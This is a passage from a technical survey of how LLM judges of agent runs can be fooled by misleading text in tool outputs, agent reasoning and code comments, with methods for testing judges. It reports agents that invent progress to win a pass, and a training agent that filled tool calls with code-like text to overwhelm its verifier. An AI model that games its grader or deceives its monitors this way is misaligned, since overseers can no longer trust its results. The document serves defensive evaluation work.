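| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 81% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | excluded | 2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 67% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 51% | 10% |

The maths column is the most alarming because the judge had the correct answer and only needed to compare it with the text, which contained no solution. The results in the middle column are partly due to the program that took the first number in the judge's reply. In the last column, the text had to beat a genuine answer from another model, and the attacker didn't know the question or whether the text would appear first or second. Comparing a suspect run with another run of the same task might therefore be safer than grading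 it alone, although this experiment didn't compare trajectories.

Results varied widely around the averages, with some searches finding a text that worked on most items and others finding almost nothing. A real attacker would keep the best text. Each search needed only 140 trial verdicts, which is cheap for anyone who knows the judge's prompt and can buy access to the same model. A warning in the judge's instructions helped some models much more than others.

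These rates are far above the 1% to 4% at which models followed the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from public web pages. The tasks differ, but the attacking models could also revise their text after every round, while most people who put instructions on a web page never find out whether they worked. A judge that ignores every instruction it finds on the open web may still follow text that an attacker has refined by testing it on that judge.

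Most of the judges in the experiment answered without extended reasoning, and each assessed a short answer that the attacker had written in full. A trajectory judge would also see other evidence, such as the bank's refusal at step 3, which could make an order less persuasive. The maths judges were also given the correct answer, which contradicted the text, but in many cases they still passed it.

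## Text that gives the judge false evidence

A judge can wrongly pass the hotel run without obeying any instruction in the tool outputs, simply by accepting the confirmation page without comparing it with the bank's refusal one step earlier.

False evidence takes several forms besides the plain false assurance. An invented tool report presents the assurance as a test result or a scanner's log, so it seems to come from software that checked something. A plausible explanation gives reasons for a wrong conclusion, and its writer may sincerely believe them. Persuasive tone uses confidence, flattery or a mention of experts without adding any facts.

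Most experiments on these forms involve models that audit code, mark maths or check answers about images. One large study uses agent trajectories, but it changes the agent's reasoning, not the tool outputs.

### Models check alarms more than assurances

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured how models respond to false reports from a tool. They gave each model functions written in C or C++, along with notes from a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it), and asked whether each function contained a security flaw. The functions came in pairs, one version with a real flaw and one after developers had fixed it. The study covers 916 pairs, eleven model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

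For each risky operation, such as reading an array entry, a note could list conditions that the code guarantees at that point or include a warning about something it doesn't guarantee. Liu and Gao built the analyser themselves, so they could control whether each note was true. They wrote the false notes so that a careful reader of the function could refute them. For example, one false note described a check on line 12, but the code contained no check there.

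There were six evidence conditions. The last column gives the number of functions each applied to in the main set of 187 pairs:

| Notes shown with the code | Version of the function | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 374 |
| All true notes | Both | 374 |
| True notes about the operations the fix touched | Both | 189 |
| True notes about other operations | Both | 183 |
| False assurance that the missing check exists | Flawed | 83 |
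| False alarm that the added check is missing | Fixed | 97 |

The key comparison is between false notes and true notes about the same operations. Both draw the model's attention to the same place, so any difference between them should come from whether the notes are true. These are the shares of correct verdicts for the first four configurations:

| Model | Flawed functions: true notes → false assurance | Fixed functions: true notes → false alarm |
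|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flaws that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with them. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was larger but was measured on only 29 functions, so it could be due to chance. In a second round with seven new models, false assurances significantly lowered detection for four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and significantly raised it for two.

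qwen-plus looked immune in the main set, but on a fresh set of functions it lost 11 points to false assurances. One good result on one set of failed runs is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

Accuracy is also a poor measure here because some models call almost everything flawed. A false alarm can't push such a model much further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

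Shift from assurances = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Shift from alarms = P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes)

Asymmetry = shift from assurances − shift from alarms

A model that followed both kinds of false note equally would have an asymmetry of zero. The seven new models averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24). False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them slightly away from "flawed". Liu and Gao had predicted this in writing before running the seven models, but published the record only afterwards. The exception was kimi-k2.6, which flagged most functions and hardly reacted to either kind of note.

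### Why the models accepted the assurances

The models' written answers suggest an explanation. When a note falsely reported that a check was missing, the models typically went to that line, found the check and dismissed the note. When a note falsely reported that a check was present, they more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on to other operations. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in at least 80% of its answers and false assurances in at least 28%. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, though qwen-plus disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms.

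To test whether false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check the notes one by one. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so most of the gap seems to come from not checking the notes. Some of it may still come from difficulty, since it takes more work to establish that a check is absent than to find one that exists. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim about 36 of the flawed functions and 48 of the fixed ones.

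In one variant, the software printed the text of each cited line next to the note that cited it, so the model could see that the line contained no check. The model still accepted the false assurances about as often as without the printed text.

The models had some reason to trust the notes, because the analysis was, according to the prompt, exact for the function's own code. But that assurance also covered the alarms, which the models disputed anyway.

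### When the text reports that the task succeeded

An assurance such as "Task succeeded" gives the judge nothing specific to look for and suggests that no more checking is needed. If trajectory judges behave like these code auditors, they are least likely to check this kind of statement, even though a false claim of success is the false statement that matters most to them.

The hotel run may be worse, because it also contains a true alarm, the declined card. A judge that treats this alarm as the auditors treated alarms will look for evidence that the payment went through, and the next page appears to provide it. The auditors were rather suspicious of true alarms too. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check the true notes, it rejected 45% of the concerns but only 2% of the guarantees.

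The judge also has less evidence to check claims against than the auditors had. Most of the functions were no longer than 150 lines, and the model could see everything it needed to refute a false note. The hotel trajectory contains a contradiction but not the database that would settle it. Liu and Gao expect mistaken guarantees from real tools to be harder to refute than the ones they made up, in which case their figures would understate the problem.

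However, most of the configurations ran with extended reasoning switched off, and none of them judged an agent. Of the two that used extended reasoning, one wasn't misled at all, and the other is the model with the uncertain drop of 14 points.

A person who wants a successful run marked as a failure, such as the rival hotel, has to plant false evidence of failure. That should be harder than faking success, as long as the judge can see the evidence that the run succeeded. So a builder who can check only some of the claims in a trajectory should start with claims of success. A separate step that did this kind of checking recovered 12 points for deepseek-chat, but the gain for qwen-plus was smaller and could be due to chance.

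*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) is mainly about planting false memories in agents, but an appendix describes a small test that is very similar to the hotel case. The agent had to run a script and decide whether a system was ready for deployment. The script did no useful work but printed the success messages that the agent framework MetaGPT uses. Srivastava and He mention interesting failures but give no figures. They left the test out of their main results because it assumes an attacker who can run scripts and control everything the agent outputs.

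That assumption is much more plausible when the agent itself has something to gain from the verdict, since coding agents routinely write and run scripts. But the agent assessed the messages in this test, so the results don't show how often a separate judge would be misled by them.

### False claims in the agent's reasoning

The largest test on real trajectories is *Gaming the Judge* (2026). It used 800 runs of web agents on 659 tasks, such as booking, shopping and finding information. A model rewrote the agent's written reasoning at each step but left the actions and screenshots unchanged, so a failed run was still a failure. Nine models then judged both versions from the reasoning, actions and screenshots.

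In one run, the agent had to find a hot spring package starting on 30 March, but clicked on 31 March. The rewritten reasoning included claims that the agent had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed the original run but passed the rewritten one, even though both included the click on the wrong date.

Two of the five rewriting strategies changed only the style. Confident wording raised the false positive rate by 5 to 10 percentage points, while careful-sounding, step-by-step reasoning had a smaller effect. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming the website for imaginary problems or quietly redefining the task. Invented progress had the largest effect, adding 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. Blaming the website raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate by half, adding 7.8 points.

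The abstract reports that false positive rates rose by up to 90%, which is a relative increase. GPT-4o passed 29% of failed runs with the original reasoning and about 56% with invented progress. Its flip rate was 42%.

A judge's ordinary accuracy didn't predict how well it would resist. The study measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines how many of the successes a judge finds with how often it is right when it passes a run. These are the results for five of the judges:

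| Judge | F1 on original runs | False positive rate on original runs | Rise with invented progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.87 | 6% | about 7.5 points |
| GLM-4.1V | 0.86 | 31% | 20 to 30 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 16% | about 7.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 29% | about 27 points |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.81 | 42% | about 36 points |

GLM-4.1V has nearly the same F1 score as o4-mini because it makes up for its many wrong passes by recognizing more of the real successes. Among these five judges, the original false positive rate looks like a better guide than F1 to how many wrong passes a judge will gain, since those that were already lenient tended to gain the most. Somebody choosing a judge should therefore ask for its false positive rate, not just a single accuracy score.

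When the judges changed a correct verdict of failure to a pass, they often believed the agent's explanation over the record of its actions. In other cases they rewarded thorough effort on a task the agent hadn't finished, or accepted an excuse. One agent failed to identify a hotel and submitted a contact form instead, and a judge counted that as success. Misreading screenshots explains only part of this, because when GPT-4o received written descriptions instead, made-up claims of progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points.

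*Gaming the Judge* held the tool outputs fixed, so it applies to misleading tool outputs only by analogy. Misleading outputs could fool judges more often or less often than the false reasoning it tested. The judges in the study had genuine screenshots that could expose the false reasoning, while a judge reading the hotel's confirmation page has a false screenshot. Many judges are also told to trust screenshots over the agent's account, which would help them reject invented reasoning but make them more likely to believe an invented page. However, the study rewrote the agent's reasoning at every step of a run, and a single misleading page among twenty accurate ones might influence a judge less.

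The judges were also 2025 models, so the figures probably don't describe the models people use as judges now. Confident reports of progress are still worth testing on any new judge, because agents produce them even when no one is attacking.

### Plausible explanations and persuasive tone

A newer study suggests that the explanation doesn't have to be deceptive. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges an image, a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The images included charts and medical scans. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, some right and some wrong, and several kinds of explanation to go with them. Cai and colleagues kept each answer the same and changed only the explanation:

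| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification did as much harm as an argument written to persuade. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, from threats to dense information, and those with the strongest rhetoric were no more effective than the others. A filter for pushy language would miss much of the harmful text.

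The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, including the right ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong. Write w for the share of wrong answers rejected and r for the share of right answers rejected, and let z turn a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(w) − z(r) measures how well the judge separates wrong answers from right ones, and

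c = ½[z(w) + z(r)] measures how strict it is.

Calculated from the averages in the table, c falls from −0.46 to −0.84 with an ordinary justification, a clear shift towards acceptance, while d′ barely changes, from 0.54 to 0.61. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judge accepted almost enough extra right answers to offset the extra wrong ones, so a tester who tracked only accuracy would have seen almost no effect.

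Generic text that gave no reasons made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made them much stricter. This suggests that text misleads a judge only if it fits the case. The hotel's confirmation page fits well because it is about the booking the user asked for. A log from an unrelated program might even count against the agent.

Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. But GPT-5.6 Luna was misled on a separate set of images, so only Gemini 3.1 Pro looks like a possible exception. Knowing the answer only partly protected judges. On easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

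Tone alone has weaker effects. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added short persuasive remarks to wrong solutions of maths problems and had 14 models mark them from 0 to 5. The remarks used seven techniques, including flattery, appeals to pity and claims that an expert had approved the solution. Among the four judges reported in detail, the largest increase from a single technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average mark on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19. The most effective technique was to suggest that the judge had approved similar work before.

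Some of the remarks lowered the marks they were meant to raise. GPT-4o gave lower marks on all six sets of problems when a solution included a claim that most people agreed with it, and on five of the six when the claim was that an expert approved. Larger models weren't reliably harder to sway, since Llama 3.1 70B was swayed more often than the 8B version. Combining two techniques raised one model's marks by up to 10.6%.

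The effect also persisted when the judge compared two solutions. With one judge and 100 problems, the persuasive remarks raised a solution's share of wins from 36% to as much as 42%. This is a small result with an older model, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that comparing runs is safer than grading them alone.

A shift of a few percent in a trajectory judge's marks matters only when a run is close to the pass threshold. Even without persuasion, the maths judges gave wrong solutions average marks of about 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5. A builder whose judge is this generous should fix that before worrying about flattery.

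### Misleading comments in code

Code can contain comments, which people and models read but the computer ignores. A comment can falsely claim that a dangerous line is safe. Studies of such comments disagree with each other more sharply than studies of any other kind of false evidence.

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that misleading code comments had almost no effect on how many flaws LLM reviewers found. He wrote 100 code samples in three programming languages, each with one known flaw, and prepared versions that differed only in their comments. The misleading comments cited security reviews that never took place, or protections elsewhere in the system. Across eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the share of flaws found changed by between −5 and +4 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.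 Elaborate fake reviews, which he tested on 30 of the samples, were no more effective at misleading the models than simpler comments.

That rules out a large effect of these comments, but not a small one. With 100 samples, even if the comments made a model miss five more flaws and find no new ones, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, report attack success rates above 90% against four systems that look for flaws in code. They used 125 flaws of one type, in which a program tries to use a memory address that may be empty. An attacking model read the system's explanation of why the code was unsafe, then wrote comments that denied a key assumption in that explanation. It presented the false claim in ten ways, such as a developer's note, a test result or a report from an analysis tool, and could revise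 each one up to five times. Comments that steered the system's reasoning or invented tool results worked best.

Some of the difference comes from the models under attack. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's four systems ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models, all much weaker than the best models Thornton tested. But model strength can't explain all of it, because Thornton also found no significant effect on three open models that detected only 53% to 72% of the flaws in the first place.

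The number of attempts probably matters more. Thornton wrote his comments in advance and never adapted them to a model. Wu and Nita-Rotaru counted an attack as successful if any of up to 60 comments produced a verdict of "safe". Suppose each comment had only a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 60 works is then

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

So a success rate above 90% doesn't mean that a typical comment works 90% of the time. The real attempts weren't independent, and revising the comments helped, but the two studies measure very different things. A simple fixed comment also succeeded far less often in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests.

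The type of flaw may also matter. Whether an address can be empty often depends on code elsewhere in the program, so a comment about that code could be true, and the model can't easily check it. Many of the flaws Thornton tested are visible in the lines themselves. He makes a similar point when he contrasts code review with AI reviews of scientific papers, where there is less to check a claim against.

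The amount of misleading text could also matter. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports that detection fell to 53% across the models it tested when the amount of misleading comments was within a certain range, but that the models treated excessive repetition as a warning sign. In files larger than 3 megabytes, detection dropped to between 12% and 18% whatever the comments said, because the harmful lines were buried in harmless code. A long trajectory might hide a declined payment in a similar way.

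Liu and Gao's false notes worked without any adaptation, while Thornton's comments didn't. One likely reason is their apparent source. The notes came in a separate block, and the prompt described the tool behind them as trustworthy. A comment comes from whoever wrote the code, who has an obvious interest in calling it safe. If that is right, a false statement in a tool output is more dangerous than the same statement in the agent's final reply, particularly when the judge's instructions describe tool outputs as reliable.

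Who wrote the text determines which of these results applies to a trajectory judge. Most web pages resemble Thornton's fixed comments. An agent that can resubmit its work after each rejection and read the judge's reasons is much closer to Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker. A builder can reduce this advantage by limiting resubmissions and withholding the judge's detailed reasons, but an honest agent would then also have less feedback to learn from.

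## Measuring how easily a judge is misled

The effect of a false statement varies so much with the model, the wording and the apparent source that no published figure can replace a test of the judge in use. In the basic test, the judge assesses each failed run twice, once as recorded and once with misleading text added, and the tester counts how often the verdict changes.

### Comparing two versions of one run

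The tester needs recorded runs whose true outcomes they know, preferably from a check of the end state, such as a query to the hotel's database. Human labels are less reliable. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 web runs that a human-labelled benchmark counted as successes, and the expert rejected 8 of them. A test that used labels like these would sometimes count a judge's correct verdict as an error.

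The tester copies each failed run and adds the text to one tool output. For a failed booking, the text might be a sentence on the last page such as "Your reservation is confirmed." Everything else stays the same, including the end state, so the judge should fail both versions.

Recorded runs suit this test better than live ones, because a live agent might behave differently after reading the text. *Gaming the Judge* had a similar problem in a preliminary experiment with two live agents, one of which was told to reason confidently and play down problems. The agents succeeded about equally often on 50 tasks, but two judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 percentage points. Because the instructions could also have changed what the agent did, the study switched to rewriting recorded runs.

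The drawback of adding text to a recorded run is that the agent can't react to it. If the page at step 2 states that the booking is complete and the agent then enters the user's card details, the judge may notice the inconsistency. Putting the text in the last tool output avoids most of this problem. The agent's final reply also matters. A judge will probably fail a run in which the agent admits that it couldn't book the room, so it makes sense to report those runs separately from the ones in which the agent claimed success.

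The tester should read the exact input the judge received before counting any flipped verdicts. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) describes an evaluation in which tool calls were missing from the judge's input even though the file checksums matched. Restoring the calls changed one measured difference from 13 to 2. Some systems leave text out on purpose. In the contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), one judge read transcripts without the attackers' injected text. A test of such a judge would find no flipped verdicts, however easily the text could have misled it.

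Models can also give different verdicts on identical input. The tester can run each version three times and take the majority verdict.

### Controls

A verdict might change because the page got longer, or because the new text drew attention to the payment. Extra versions of each run help to separate these effects from the effect of a false statement:

| Starting run | Text added to the tool output | What it measures |
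|---|---|---|
| Failed | The reservation is confirmed (false) | How often the false statement produces a wrong pass |
| Failed | The hotel's breakfast hours, at equal length | How often any extra text changes the verdict |
| Failed | The bank declined the card (true) | Whether mentioning the payment changes the verdict |
| Successful | The reservation failed (false) | How often a false statement produces a wrong failure |
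| Successful | The hotel's breakfast hours, at equal length | How often any extra text produces a wrong failure |

Like Liu and Gao's true notes about the code, the true statement should cover the same subject as the false one.

The tester can then move the false statement to an earlier page or into a program's printed output, and attribute it to the booking site, the bank, a guest or an automated checker. Changing the position and the author one at a time shows which of them affects the judge. A builder could use the results to decide which sources the judge needs the most protection from.

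### A worked example

Suppose a judge assesses 200 failed runs. It wrongly passes 16 of the clean versions and 52 of the versions with misleading text:

| | Passes with the text | Fails with the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the clean version | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Failed the clean version | 38 | 146 | 184 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

The false positive rate rises 18 percentage points, from 8% (16/200) to 26% (52/200). The flip rate is 20.7% (38/184).

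The two figures differ because the rise is the 38 flips minus the 2 corrected verdicts, divided by all 200 runs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 12 to 24 points for the rise and 15% to 27% for the flip rate.

Now suppose the breakfast hours flip 5 of the same 184 verdicts, or 2.7%. Then about 18 points of the flip rate come from what the misleading text claims, and the rest would have happened with any extra text.

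What if the misleading text flips none of 200 correct verdicts? If the true flip rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)²⁰⁰

This chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 1.8%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The test would rule out a flip rate of 10% for this text on this kind of run, but not one of 1%. At 1%, a company whose judge correctly fails 10,000 runs a year would get about 100 wrong passes if the text appeared in all of them.

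Even if no verdict flipped in the test, a different sentence, a different kind of task or the next version of the model could still produce flips. If all 200 runs contained the same sentence, they would give strong evidence about that sentence only. The result also wouldn't show that the judge can resist an author who keeps revising the text until it works.

### Why a high detection rate can mean nothing

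Another way to test a judge is to plant mistakes in the agent's conduct and measure the share that the judge catches, known as its recall. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, showed that recall can be high even when the judge cannot see the mistakes.

The study used a simulated customer-support desk where an agent handles refund requests. A written procedure tells the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue a refund or escalate the case, and reply to the customer. A script that always follows this procedure produced the clean runs. Mohammadi created each faulty run by making one change to a clean run and replaying the edited tool calls in the simulated system, so every tool output was genuine.

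This gave 400 runs with exact labels and no human annotation. There were 100 clean runs and 50 runs for each of six faults. Every faulty run came from a clean run, its parent.

Four of the faults left the agent's reply unchanged: looking up the order again instead of reading the policy, requesting the policy for an invented product, skipping the eligibility check, and refunding the wrong amount. One judge, based on Qwen2.5 14B, received only the customer's request and the reply, so its input for these 200 faulty runs was identical to its input for the clean runs they were made from. Its recall was still between 34% and 76%, depending on the fault.

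The judge caught these faults only because it flagged many runs, including clean ones. For example, it flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs with a full-price refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in three other scenarios. Recall was highest for faults that could occur only when a refund was due, because the judge often flagged those runs even when they were clean.

Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination:

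Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

For the four faults that the judge couldn't see, Δ was zero. Across all six faults, its recall was 61% and it flagged 33% of clean runs. The difference of 28 points overstates how well it detected faults. Its Δ was only 0.16, partly because many of the faults were in scenarios where it also flagged the clean runs.

These are the results for all five judges:

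| Judge | Recall | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 61% | 33 of 100 | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0 of 100 | +0.83 |
| The same, majority of three verdicts | 84% | 1 of 100 | +0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100 of 100 | −0.01 |
| Fixed rules, no model | 67% | 0 of 100 | +0.60 |

Anyone choosing by recall would pick the Llama judge, which flagged 397 of the 400 runs and couldn't tell good ones from bad ones.

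Separating serious faults from minor ones doesn't solve the problem. The judge that saw only the reply caught 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of the other faults. With pairing, these figures fall to +0.39 and +0.05.

In October, Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model. The reply-only judge's recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%, although its prompt and the runs hadn't changed, and Δ was again zero. Someone who tests clean runs in August and altered runs in October could therefore mistake the effect of the software update for an effect of the text. Testing both sets of runs in the same session avoids this problem.

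The October tests also separated the effect of what the judge saw from the effect of its instructions. When the judge saw every step, its Δ on the four faults was +0.69 with instructions to judge only the reply and +1.00 with instructions to check each step.

One of the two remaining faults, which is closer to misleading text, was an invented promise in the agent's reply. Mohammadi used four of these, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that no tool output mentioned. The judge that checked every step flagged an invented voucher in all 8 runs where it appeared, but flagged the other three promises in only 1 of 42 runs. In 11 of its misses, it named the invented sentence and accepted it. Testing only the voucher would have overstated how often this judge catches invented promises.

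The study covers one simulated support desk and two small models. Real mistakes may also be harder to catch than planted ones. When Mohammadi had a model handle 60 cases itself, a rule checker found 13 runs in which the agent had stopped too early. The judge flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi had planted.

Pairing also helps in testing misleading text, because a judge that marks every run as failed has a flip rate of zero. The tester can expose such a judge by matching each failed run with a successful one and adding the same text to both. In the worked example, the judge marks 92% of the clean failed runs as failed. If it also marks 12% of the matching successful runs as failed, its Δ is 0.80. With the misleading text, those rates fall to 74% and perhaps 10%, so Δ drops to 0.64. In that case, the text has made the judge both more lenient and worse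 at telling success from failure.

### The closest published test

No arXiv preprint appears to have measured how a trajectory judge's verdicts change when misleading text is inserted into tool outputs. Several papers come close. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites recorded agent transcripts so that they should pass or fail, but the tool edits the agent's messages rather than tool outputs. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, defines an edit that corrupts a tool's output, but reports results only for judges of ordinary text. Nguyen and colleagues and Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, had judges read runs containing planted instructions, but those instructions were meant for the agent rather than the judge.

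The nearest equivalent is an experiment by Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They added a false statement to the judge's instructions that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached a confident verdict. This verdict was always the opposite of the one the judge had given without the statement. Four judges assessed about 980 runs each, covering file and database tasks, web research, command-line work and software repairs. The judges saw the whole trajectory and could investigate, for example by querying the database or running code. Each judge assessed each version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

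| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |

In one run, the judge confirmed that the agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, but still marked the run as a failure, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." When either Claude model misjudged a run, it had usually found the right answer and then abandoned it. So a judge with access to the environment can still be misled by a false claim about the outcome.

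False reports of failure were more effective than false reports of success on four of the five sets of tasks. On the database tasks, they overturned 61% of correct verdicts, compared with 34% for false reports of success. The exception was software repair, where false reports of failure overturned 21% and false reports of success 36%. The overall pattern conflicts with Liu and Gao's finding that code auditors resist false alarms better than false assurances. One possible reason is that Liu and Gao's false alarms pointed to a particular line, which the auditor could check. The expert's note was only a general claim that the agent had left some requirements unmet, and a judge can nearly always find something that might count as an unmet requirement. Until someone tests this directly, it isn't safe for a builder to assume that faking a failure is harder than faking a success.

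Brown and colleagues also varied the note itself, using Sonnet 4.6. Here the judge read a failed run and marked which errors from a fixed list it contained, while the note claimed that the run contained the listed errors. The percentages are the share of the errors left unmarked without the note that the judge marked after reading it:

| What they varied | Strongest version | Weakest version |
|---|---|---|
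| Type of statement | States that the errors are there: 65% | Asks the judge to check for them: 22% |
| Claimed author | Domain expert: 80% | Another LLM judge: 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely": 62% | "Possibly": 22% |
| Position | Judge's standing instructions: 77% | Five extra agent messages in the trajectory: 34% |

A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as neutral text of the same length. When a note did make a claim, the claim itself therefore caused most of the effect. A tester can establish this only with a neutral control.

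The experiment never placed the note in a tool output. The note had less effect among the agent's messages than in the judge's own instructions, which a judge has good reason to trust. It would probably have less effect on a web page too, though the experiment can't show how much less. A fake booking confirmation might be more convincing than an expert's opinion, because it looks like evidence of the outcome.

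### Agreement with human labels

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels or known outcomes on ordinary runs. The four judges that Brown and colleagues tested scored within six points of each other on that measure. However, the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned ranged from 11% to 38%, and was highest for the most accurate judge.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect even when it is measured with the misleading text present, as with Cai and colleagues' judges. Sonnet 4.6 was right 74.7% of the time without the note and 75.1% with it, because it corrected 81 errors and made 78 new ones.

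Agreement with people is still worth measuring because it shows whether a judge can do its ordinary job. Nguyen and colleagues compared their judge with human consensus using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The single judge scored 0.53 and a committee of three models scored 0.92, which is a good reason to prefer the committee for their benchmark. But these scores measure how well the judges recognized agents that had obeyed planted instructions, so a sentence written to mislead all three models could still succeed.

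*ARE* (2025) describes a platform for building and testing agents. Its verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. The developers also altered correct runs and checked whether the verdict changed only when the alteration made the run wrong. This is close to a paired test, but it depends on the developers thinking of the right alterations.

### Why fixed test phrases understate the risk

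*Gaia2* (2026) reports that researchers used an early version of the benchmark's verifier to reward an agent during training, and the agent found a weakness they had apparently missed. It learned to fill its tool calls with text that looked like increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language model inside the verifier, which then passed runs that should have failed. Adding a check on the style of the agent's text fixed this particular problem.

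Someone writing a list of test phrases would be very unlikely to include such text. People tend to write phrases they would find persuasive, and these may be quite different from the ones that mislead a model. A fixed list also doesn't change in response to the judge, while an agent in training or a patient attacker can keep whatever works. Gros and Gleave's searches, and the repeated attempts in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's study, show how much this kind of adaptation helps.

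Even small changes to a fixed phrase affect how many verdicts it overturns. Brown and colleagues found that the expert's confident note overturned an average of 31% of correct verdicts, while a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run overturned 11%. A tester who tried only the weaker note would have missed most of the effect.

An average can understate how easily an attacker could mislead a judge. Suppose a tester tries ten phrases, nine of which flip 2% of verdicts and one of which flips 40%. The average is just under 6%, but an attacker who finds the most effective phrase can flip 40%. The tester should therefore report the worst result as well as the average, and confirm it on new runs because the highest of ten results is partly luck. If someone might tailor text to the judge, the test should also include an automated search for effective wording.

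## Choosing how much of the transcript the judge sees

If a judge does badly in these tests, its builder can leave some of the misleading text out of the view it sees, v(τ). An instruction that isn't in the view can't influence the verdict. But the tool outputs that contain the misleading text also contain most of the evidence about whether the task succeeded.

Here are five possible views of the hotel run, in which the bank declined the card at step 3 and the page at step 4 falsely confirmed the booking:

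| View | What the judge reads | Text kept out | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | Everything, including the refusal and the false confirmation | None | None |
| Actions without tool outputs | The request, the search, the card submission, the opening of another page and the final reply | Both pages and any orders on them | The bank's refusal |
| Named fields from the tool outputs | Price: 280 euros; payment: declined; reservation: confirmed | Full sentences, including orders | Anything the builder didn't define a field for |
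| Summary by a separate model | The bank declined the card, and a later page reported a confirmed reservation | The pages' own wording | Anything the summary omits |
| One field and one yes/no question | Reservation: confirmed. Does this show a completed booking? | Nearly everything | The bank's refusal |

### Removing the tool outputs

Showing the judge the full trajectory gives it the best chance of noticing that the refusal and the confirmation conflict. It also exposes the judge to every instruction and false claim in the tool outputs, and in a long trajectory the refusal may be one line among thousands.

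Without tool outputs, the judge can no longer read the false confirmation, but it can't read the refusal either. An agent that booked the room successfully could have taken exactly the same actions and sent the same reply. Write τ₊ for that successful run and τ₋ for the failed one. If the two views are identical, then

v(τ₊) = v(τ₋), so J(v(τ₊)) = J(v(τ₋))

A judge that gives consistent verdicts must get one of the two runs wrong, however capable the model is. For the same reason, Mohammadi's reply-only judge could not detect four kinds of fault. The agent's actions may still contain a hint. An agent that opens another page after paying may have run into trouble, but careful agents also check successful bookings.

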